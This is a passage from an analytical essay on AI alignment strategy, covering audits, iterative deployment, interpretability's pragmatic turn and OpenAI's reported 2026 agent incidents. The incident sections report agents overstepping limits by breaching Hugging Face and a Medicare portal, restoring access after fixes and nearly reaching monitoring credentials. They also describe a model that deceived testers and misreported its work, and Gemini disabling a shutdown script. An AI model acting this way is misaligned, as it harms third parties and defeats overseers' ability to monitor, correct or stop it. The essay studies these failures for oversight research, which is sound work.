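Withholding the model is better than restricting it only when q is above 17.5%, because restriction prevents most of the harm while sacrificing less than a third as much. If an audit with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm, a 20% prior probability of misalignment rises to about 82%, which easily justifies withholding the model. A prior of 1% rises to only about 15%, and restriction is then slightly better.

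These thresholds fall as the possible harm grows. If a misaligned model would do 10,000 units of harm, and each response prevented the same share of it as before, withholding the model would be worthwhile once the probability of misalignment reached 0.1%. A model that began with a 20% chance of being misaligned would still have a 2.6% chance after passing the audit, which is far above that threshold. The developers should therefore withhold it whether or not the alarm goes off. A moderately good audit can thus be too weak to change what should be done in the view of somebody who believes in one critical try and is not already confident of the model, although it may decide the question for somebody who thinks the harm would be limited.

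People will not agree on these numbers, and Redwood Research doubts that evidence from a model's internals would persuade enough of them to make a large sacrifice. Its essay describes a hypothetical tool, well supported by theory and experiment, that accurately reports what a model expects to happen. The tool indicates that an action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can understand how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood expects that this would not be enough to trigger a strong response, and neither would a deception probe that became more active whenever the model had a fake opportunity to escape. It thinks the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

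This is a prediction about people, not a claim that the evidence would be weak. It seems right for the most expensive decisions, since a company's leaders would have to give up a valuable product because of a probe result that few of them could check. One commenter took it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings better, so that the relevant people would understand why a suspicious probe result was alarming.

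Internal evidence can also help developers find behavioural evidence. If they find a suspicious feature, they might use it to search for an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. They have to be careful, because with enough searching they might be able to make any model look misaligned. If the model has already done something suspicious, such as sabotaging a piece of safety research, its internals could help show whether this was a mistake or part of a plan.

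Restricting a model requires less agreement than shutting it down. A company's own staff could stop giving it certain tasks, or change the safeguards they use when it works for them, even if nobody else agreed to a shutdown. According to the essay, they will probably avoid measures that greatly increase the cost of safety, but knowing that a model is seriously misaligned should still change how they use it. To do this well, they need some idea of which situations are dangerous, because a vague warning would not tell them what to forbid.

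Olah's fourth hope, using a trained model as a microscope, would restrict the model very severely. Developers would look inside it to extract what it had learned about the world, without letting it act or even using its answers. Olah contrasted Google Translate's translations with an interface that would reveal all the knowledge of language inside the system. People might get some benefit this way from a model they did not trust to act. Olah agreed that such systems would probably not compete with agents. Hubinger thought that a group of developers with a strong lead and very good interpretability tools might manage with them for quite some time. But developers would need to understand a model far better to use it this way than to decide to withhold it, and the model's fault might distort what they extract.

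Steering requires different evidence, because developers have to know which direction in the activations is responsible for the bad behaviour, and that changing it removes that behaviour without causing something worse. Braun's experiments showed that the same vector can help on one prompt and push the model the wrong way on another. A deceptive model already behaves well in tests, so better behaviour there would not show that steering had worked. Steering is therefore better used to supplement other restrictions than to justify releasing a model that developers would otherwise withhold.

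Warnings have little downside, and they may be most useful when alignment failures are correlated, which is when retries are least useful. A fault in one company's model is then evidence that other models trained in similar ways have it too. Warnings also address the risk from competitors, which withholding a model alone does not. Suppose that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, so that withholding prevented only eight of the 100 units of harm. Withholding would then not be worth the ten units it sacrifices, even if the developers were certain that their own model was misaligned. This example puts numbers on the commenter's objection to interpretability and shows that the value of a finding depends on whether rivals respond to it as well.

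Kokotajlo reports that in several wargames at the AI Futures Project, AI systems told their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed to pause or slow down. The players acting as executives overruled these explicit warnings because a rival or China would race ahead. The people who ran the wargames were already worried about racing, so the results are weak evidence of what real executives would do.

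Redwood Research suggests that internal evidence might instead trigger enforceable commitments that a company had already made. These could even form a legal contract, in effect a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. The parties would have to agree in advance on which detector to use, how strong its signal must be, and who would read it. They would be more likely to settle these terms fairly before a finding, when neither side knew which model the contract would stop.

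## Correcting mistakes after deployment

Even a good audit will pass some faulty models. If people have only one critical try, any of those models could cause an irreversible failure. But the companies that build the most capable models mostly plan on noticing their mistakes while they can still correct them.

### Two plans for learning from failure

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains how the company's view of AGI changed. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers who expect such a jump can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI gives this as its reason for not releasing GPT-2 at first. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks developers can make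 the next system safe by learning from the current one. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems in steps, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to later systems. It might keep riskier models in controlled settings or offer them only to trusted users.

This is an argument that experience with one system carries over to the next. It does not show that people would survive every failure, and OpenAI doesn't claim they would. The company includes "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms, and calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. Capabilities can also grow smoothly while their consequences change abruptly, as when a river rises an inch a day and then one day overflows its banks.

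Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where the statement puts the burden of proof. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that he thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Iterative deployment makes this burden hard to assign, because much of the evidence about a model comes from using it. Developers who must prove a model safe before release have to do without that evidence. If they can instead keep releasing models until there is proof of danger, that proof may come from an accident.

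Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan that begins before release. The author doubts that researchers will soon be able to predict whether an attempt to align a model will succeed, but thinks they can catch and fix the attempts that fail. Developers would audit a model at several points in training, using interpretability and other methods in parallel. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its approximate cause, rewind training as far as needed and try again. They would release the model only when it appeared well aligned, and would then keep monitoring it. If they repeatedly failed in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment seemed intractable.

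The plan rests on the hypothesis that the process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that no longer shows warning signs is very likely to be aligned. The second part is harder to defend, because each round slightly favours models whose misalignment the tests miss. The author thinks a full set of excellent bumpers might withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three could fail within a handful.

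A simple calculation shows how the number of bumpers could make that much difference. Suppose each bumper misses one misaligned model in five, and their mistakes are independent. Two bumpers together miss one in 25, so if developers tested ten misaligned models, there would be a 34% chance that at least one got through. Six bumpers together miss about one in 15,600, so even if developers tested 1,000 misaligned models, the chance would be only 6%. The real risk could be much higher if the bumpers share a weakness.

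The author limits the plan to early AGI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. With systems that reason much better than people, the rounds may never end, and a model that passes may have gotten around the tests in a way no person could foresee. The author hopes that earlier, aligned systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. So the plan doesn't rule out a critical try later. It also largely abandons the highly confident, principled arguments for safety that people who demand full understanding want.

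### Four conditions for correcting a mistake

For either plan to work, people must notice a failure while they can still act on it, and find its cause in time to prevent irreparable harm. They must also learn something from the failure that applies to the next system.

The first three conditions determine r, the chance of correcting a failure, which the earlier calculation about audits treated as a single number:

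r = v × s × d,

where v is the chance that people notice the failure, s is the chance that they can then still act, and d is the chance that they then diagnose and fix it in time. If each is 90%, r is only 73%. For r to reach 90%, each has to be about 97%. The fourth condition is separate, because people might repair one system perfectly and learn nothing useful about its successor.

### Wentworth's objection

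The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the main objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He agrees that engineers in most fields succeed by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks people probably survive if this works for AI, so most of the danger lies in cases where it doesn't. He wants researchers to concentrate on those cases.

The conclusion also depends on what research can achieve in each case. Suppose there is an 80% chance that iteration works, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does, and a 20% chance that it fails, with a 50% risk if it does. The two cases contribute 4 and 10 percentage points of risk, so most of the risk comes from the second, as Wentworth argues. But halving the risk in the first case would remove two points, while reducing it by a tenth in the second would remove only one. Researchers might also make iteration more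 likely to work, for example with tools that reveal hidden failures. Shifting five percentage points of probability from the second case to the first would remove 2.25 points of risk.

Wentworth's examples break different conditions for correcting mistakes. In a fast, discontinuous takeoff, people could not act after a failure, and earlier systems might have taught them little. OpenAI replies that progress has been continuous so far. That is a reasonable basis for planning the next release, but it cannot guarantee that the next increase in capability will be small.

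Deceptive alignment prevents people from noticing a failure. *Putting up Bumpers* replies that a deceptive model would have to hide its intentions from tests of its behaviour, its written reasoning and its internals, while recognising which opportunities to misbehave were real. This reply is good for a model of roughly human ability but weaker for more capable models, as its author accepts.

Developers can also hide failures from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers are no better off. He thinks the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce behaviour that people rate highly. Training removes some faults but also favours those that people overlook. The executive could check for hidden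 failures by asking customers directly, and AI developers can check for them with tests they keep out of training.

Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that people with only twentieth-century capabilities found it hard to wipe out the species. The argument that hidden problems could lead to extinction therefore also depends on a claim about how much damage a hidden failure could do.

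His next example is an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator. The generator works as promised, its owner publishes the plans, and people later discover that it is easy to turn into a bomb. The owner never asked about bombs, and testing the generator as a power source would not have led anyone to ask. Releasing the plans to a few experts first would probably have helped, since one of them would surely have asked. It would help less with a technology whose dangers no expert could guess.

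Wentworth's medieval lord is in that position. He watches an enemy make gunpowder and sees only a strange ritual. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough to judge between them, so he can't diagnose the danger before the explosion. He might learn the truth by making a little powder and lighting it, but Wentworth points out that the lord would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust. A small trial works when it shows the danger at a scale people can survive, but not when the danger appears only at full scale or the adviser can exploit the trial.

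Leaded petrol does not meet the condition about time. It made engines run more smoothly, but the harm emerged only after decades of widespread use. People eventually recognised the problem and withdrew the fuel, so the failure was recoverable, though very slowly. Faster measurements would help if people knew what to measure. Experts might tell them, but Wentworth notes that people without expertise often cannot distinguish good experts from bad ones.

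His last case, which he takes from Christiano, is about what counts as a failure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work, but they can't learn in the same way how to help Bob decide whether he *should*, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Developers who optimise for what they can measure might gradually produce a society that looks satisfied but is worse off. A partial reply is that the more urgent task is narrower, and developers don't need a theory of the good society to see that an AI should not break into another company's servers. Still, avoiding every such break-in would not prevent the slow decline that Christiano describes.

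### When OpenAI noticed its failures in 2026

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 offer a test of the first three conditions, because their dates show how long each step took.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When OpenAI told outsiders | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | July 20–21 | OpenAI began stopping evaluations on July 19 |
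| Access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Portal taken offline on September 15 |
| Unauthorised internet access during training | September 20 | 15 minutes later | September 25 | OpenAI stopped the run about 2.5 hours after the alert |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results | Before release | During internal tests | September 28 | OpenAI shelved the October release |

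Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's agents broke into the platform while taking a test of their hacking skills. The first sign of the unauthorised communication behind the breach dates from May 12, and an internal team noticed some of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security investigation, fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had restored their unauthorised access.

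So people had seen part of the problem more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know of the communication or understand its significance. None of Wentworth's examples quite matches this, because here the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. His example of the software executive does match another finding. During training, agents increasingly used unintended methods to complete tasks, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI discovered how much this had increased only when it reviewed the records afterward.

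Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). The failure was visible partly because Hugging Face had competent security staff. OpenAI's account is the main source for the missed signs in May and June. OpenAI had asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

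By August 26, OpenAI had responded to the breach by pausing some training, putting its largest planned run on hold, and requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning when they used tools in training and evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring using hindsight from this incident, so the claim is better evidence that OpenAI learned from this failure than that its monitoring would catch a different one.

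OpenAI took longer to discover the Medicare incident. In June, one of its agents gained access to non-public statistics on the portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while researching medical spending. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company found out only through a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face breach in July. If that breach had also gone unnoticed, the Medicare incident might still be unknown.

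Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had recorded the access by August 12 but took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, almost three months after the agent had got in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anybody's medical records, but anyone else who discovered the weakness during those months could have used it.

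Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately, even if it has only partial information, and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. OpenAI had already begun publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six.

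The September incident is a fairer test of the new monitoring because it happened after the changes. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI received an alert within 15 minutes, compared with eight days from the start of the Hugging Face breach. Stopping the run took much longer than the 30 minutes allowed for severe alerts, though it is unclear whether this alert counted as severe. OpenAI then paused training and tool use with its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after using agents to search for remaining weaknesses and fixing those they found.

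Detecting one case quickly does not show how many others went unnoticed. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the plan in *Putting up Bumpers*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, exceeded its authority and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI shelved the planned commercial release because of these results, which is good evidence that its tests can affect its decisions. But the model's deception was clumsy enough for people to notice, so the case doesn't show whether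 the tests would detect more skilful deception.

The other three incidents occurred during internal training and evaluation, mainly with research models that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran these evaluations with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI described it in 2025, focuses on what people learn from releasing a model in steps. These agents reached other organisations' systems before any release, so there is also reason to want a safety case before training.

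OpenAI also has an internal example of the process working as intended. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. It published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

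### Later incidents and a system that could win

More incidents emerged in the autumn. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company on November 16, citing at least 80 incidents and accusing it of testing dangerous systems without adequate protection. OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and said the whole industry faced similar risks. The company has since begun giving several outside research groups access to its internal systems, although one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

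Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared an unauthorised action a few weeks earlier but had not carried it out. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. If so, trying to fix one problem had caused another. This time people noticed before any harm occurred, but OpenAI was not sure of the cause.

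People survived all these failures and changed their practices because of them, but no system involved had a decisive strategic advantage. OpenAI could stop the July evaluations and lock away the main model's weights, and Hugging Face could revoke the stolen credentials. The incidents therefore can't show whether people would learn enough from such failures to succeed with a system that could defeat them.

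Even for similar systems, the record gives only a loose upper bound on the risk. If the 80 incidents in the California lawsuit were independent and equally dangerous, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 4% of such incidents would be unrecoverable. That bound would not apply to an AI that could take over, because it would not belong to the same group.

Someone who shares Christiano's view can still take encouragement from 2026, when agents cheated, cooperated without permission and ignored the limits of their tasks while people could still stop them, and OpenAI began training its models against these behaviours. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could answer that the agents often wrote plainly what they were doing, sometimes admitting that it was probably unauthorised. OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading such statements, and a system with a real chance of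 winning would have a reason not to write them. OpenAI traces the July attack mainly to agents trying to cheat on a test, so the attack is weak evidence about a model that hides a long-term goal.

The July incident also came close to the problem that ended the Viking 1 mission. After breaching Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Axios reports that this access let them read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If they had used those credentials to disable the tool, OpenAI might have lost one of its ways of noticing the failure.

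## The turn from full reverse-engineering to partial tools

Several interpretability teams gave up on fully understanding networks. Google DeepMind's team has explained its change of course in the most detail, first in experimental results in March 2025 and then in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December. Its reasons were mostly about what the research had achieved, and critics had raised some of them years earlier. OpenAI's plan to learn from each failure treats most mistakes as correctable, and that view might also help explain the change if interpretability researchers had come to share it.

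### Critics before the change

Segerie, who had argued in 2023 that people could do better without interpretability, also gave figures for how many junior researchers were choosing it. One commenter objected that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. The commenter thought the hope of a principled understanding of deep learning justified the work by itself, but agreed that too many people were probably doing it.

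Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort had explained little about how AI systems behave, because systems this complex may not reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. They preferred to start from broad patterns in a network's activity. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. He was surprised by how many readers disagreed.

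Some researchers had already moved away from full reverse-engineering. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Daniel Tan (2024) explained that he wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs. He was interested in how a model does modular addition only if the methods would help with those larger questions.

These criticisms are about how much interpretability can achieve and how many people should work on it. They would apply even if people had only one try.

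### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

The DeepMind team had been among the main developers of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. In an earlier progress update, the team had named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. By 2025 it wanted to know whether they helped with anything practical. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually support ambitious uses, they should already make it possible to do something that was difficult without them.

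The team chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. It disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. It also made dangerous-looking requests innocuous by adding instructions, such as asking the model only to count the words. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were not in the training data.

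The team compared a baseline linear probe, which read all the activations at one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with a sparse probe, which could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the baseline to do better on familiar kinds of prompt and the sparse probe on new kinds, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

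The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on new kinds of prompt. A probe using a single feature could not even fit the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked well on similar prompts, but did worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds. The team had predicted the opposite. It suspected that its autoencoders were at a disadvantage because it had not trained them on real conversations, but further training on conversations closed only about half the gap.

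Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations. The probe's score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on new kinds of prompt it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with the improved one. So the reconstructions had probably lost information about harmful intent. This result matters more to anybody hoping to list every feature of a model, because it suggests that the list would leave out part of what the model represents about a danger people already look for.

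The comparison between probes is weaker evidence against that hope. A baseline of 0.999 leaves almost no room for another method to do better. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, while Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features to find problems nobody had thought of.

The autoencoders did help with something like this. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison. The ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the autoencoders were.

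Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many more datasets and similarly found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat the baselines. Simpler methods could also find accidental patterns in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that promising results had repeatedly misled them, because the advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, which makes the negative result more credible. But two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind experiments, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. A separate study by Bricken and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

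Smith and colleagues were influenced more by the wider pattern of results than by their own, which they did not consider sufficient reason to change direction. That pattern included disappointing results on steering and on making models forget information. They thought that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should be easier to find cases where the autoencoders beat simpler tools. They also could not tell which of the flaws were fixable. They decided to give research on autoencoders a lower priority but to keep using them to investigate unexplained behaviour.

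### A real goal and a proxy task

The December post turned this experience into a general method. Researchers first choose a goal that would help AGI go well, which the team calls a North Star. Because the goal usually concerns future models, they then need a proxy task, which measures progress towards it on today's models. They try the simplest tools first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They develop something more complicated only if those fail.

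One project the team supervised followed this order. Its goal was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training. For the proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained such a cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

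A proxy task is useful only if success on it would make researchers more confident about the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test set full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception entirely. Researchers therefore have to keep checking how the task might differ from the real goal, and replace it if it no longer reflects that goal.

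More exploratory projects can start without a proxy task. The team recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, exploring it for a fixed period, and then looking for a task that would test what the researchers think they have found. The team itself aims for a first answer within two weeks. If researchers still have no such task, it advises them to extend the period no more than once.

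The team used the simplest tools to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and had been told that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation.

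This is good evidence that the model was confused, and getting it took far less work than tracing circuits would have. It would be less convincing for a model that hid its motives, because such a model could claim to be confused in its written reasoning, then comply once that excuse was gone. The team's method allows more complicated tools in that case, but only if somebody realises that the simple explanation may be wrong.

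### Why the team changed course

One reason was slow progress. Google DeepMind says near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes it hard to interpret experiments that remove part of a network, and models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and tool use. Models built to be interpretable are also too expensive to use at the frontier, and this shows no sign of changing.

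The team had also spent much of 2024 improving the wrong measure, trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Its scores improved, but it didn't know what a lower error would let anyone do. It says it learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make any activation interpretable, and far more once it tested the method on practical tasks.

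Meanwhile, models have become more useful to study. They now show behaviour that safety researchers previously had to imagine or produce artificially, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. Researchers have also become better at planting hidden goals and other faults in models, so they can check their conclusions against a known answer.

Timelines also mattered. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrived in two to five years. But it says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research progresses faster with it. The team now thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to work.

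The team's reasons do not include a belief that mistakes can be corrected. The post separately lists two premises behind its approach: the researchers' main priority is for AGI to go well, and they want results within about ten years. Neither premise depends on what happens after a failure. The team does assume that experience with current models will carry over to more dangerous ones. If AGI comes soon, the team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models. This puts the team closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky on how much people can learn beforehand, but the assumption is compatible with having only one try at the end.

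Somebody who believed in one critical try could also turn from full reverse-engineering to partial tools. Suppose the risk of an irreversible failure is 20%, and complete understanding would reduce it to 1%, but the research has only a 5% chance of succeeding in time. On average, that research removes 0.95 percentage points of risk. Partial tools with an 80% chance of reducing the risk to 17% remove 2.4 points. With these invented numbers, the ambitious research would be better only if its chance of succeeding in time were above about 13%. The choice therefore depends on how tractable each kind of research is, even if no failure is recoverable.

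The fear of one critical try, or the loss of that fear, therefore explains little of DeepMind's retreat. At most, the team's willingness to leave parts of a model unexplained implies a belief that mistakes can be corrected. The team thinks some clear structure in networks accounts for the main features of their behaviour, but that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. It is content to ignore the messy part or limit its effects. Someone who thinks the unexamined part may contain a dangerous fault would find this hard to accept without other safeguards or a chance to correct the failure later. But the team may also accept the gap because it sees no way to close it, as Nanda's earlier doubts about reliable safeguards for superintelligence suggest.

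### Anthropic's target for 2027

Other researchers drew a different conclusion from similar worries. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, because they would have so much autonomy and be so central to the economy and national security.

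Both Amodei and the DeepMind team feared that AGI might come soon. Amodei wanted companies to speed up interpretability and governments to give it more time, for example by restricting chip exports to China. The DeepMind team looked for work that would produce useful results sooner. They differed mainly over whether the ambitious work would succeed. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. If the DeepMind team had shared his forecast, ambitious research would have met their ten-year requirement.

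Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is less than full understanding, although Amodei says the field has been trying to build the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He also says the race is not all or nothing, because each advance makes it easier to find and diagnose problems.

The deadline has not passed, but the results Anthropic published in 2025 were far from the target. Its tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried, and its best-known auditing game tested whether teams could find a single planted goal. Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple steering vector when Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has succeeded, because researchers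 can count the problems an audit missed only in models where they planted them.

Meeting the target would not satisfy somebody who wanted near certainty either. Suppose "most" meant detecting 80% of misaligned models, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A model with a 20% chance of being misaligned before the audit would still have a 5% chance after passing. This would be a large improvement, but it is 50 times the 0.1% used earlier as an example of a strict standard.

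The retreat from full reverse-engineering was uneven elsewhere too. OpenAI published its work on sparse circuits in November 2025, and Gao defended the ambitious goal in an essay four days after DeepMind announced its change. DeepMind also kept working on the old tools, and later in December it announced Gemma Scope 2, a new version of its public collection of sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team says that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, and that its own claim is about what an additional researcher should work on.

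### Ngo and Shah on marginal gains

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, started the longest argument under the Google DeepMind post. He was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact within ten years because, he argued, it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton, for example, could not have said how mechanics would change the world before he invented it. Ngo also thought a generation of AI safety researchers had become "marginalist", looking for modest improvements or evidence that would persuade politicians, and no longer trying to solve alignment. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in this direction, though more principled than most of his examples.

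Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that some people believe such approaches can substantially reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress happens this way. He thought that monitoring models' written reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe. He conceded that people might not be able to know in advance that the problem was solved.

Ngo then said he had used "marginalist" for two things, political work and engineering. He most wanted scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He had not always cared about that, but had changed his mind. He thought engineering might still reduce the risk, but only if people got lucky, and that it could also easily do harm. Mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, so he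 had a particular reason to regret DeepMind's change.

Shah was surprised to learn that Ngo put the chance of doom below 50%. If the outcome is uncertain, he argued, many things should be able to improve it. He was thinking of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. If the chance of success is p, a small improvement of size x in people's overall position raises it by about

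p(1 − p)x.

When the chance of success is 50%, an improvement of 0.1 raises it by 2.5 percentage points. When the chance is 1% or 99%, the same improvement raises it by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks doom is almost certain can therefore consistently expect little from small improvements, but that view is harder to defend for someone who puts the chance near 50%.

Shah mentioned some exceptions. There might be a 70% chance that success is almost guaranteed and a 30% chance that failure is. Small improvements would then hardly matter, even though the overall chance of success would be about 70%. People might also be unable to tell which changes are improvements, which seems closest to Ngo's view. Shah accepted that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thought engineering was still clearly beneficial on average.

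Ngo and Shah's disagreement comes close to the question of one critical try when they discuss knowing in advance whether a method will work. If people can correct a failure, they can find out afterwards that a method didn't work. If they can't, they have to rely on the method without knowing, which makes Ngo's demand much more attractive. Shah's position still doesn't depend on failures being correctable, because reducing the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is worthwhile even if nobody can be sure of avoiding it. In 2019 he had expected researchers to correct problems as they arose, but he did not rely on that here.

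The team partly accepts Ngo's argument about breakthroughs. It agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it thinks researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

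### Whether proxy scores replace understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, makes a different objection. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, but under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with methods that need fewer because they don't look inside a model. Research then survives if it scores well enough, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay argues that researchers should commit to either scores or understanding, because those who pursue both will eventually put scores first. Its example is tools that describe a model's activations in words. These tools may invent thoughts the model never had, and researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to the description.

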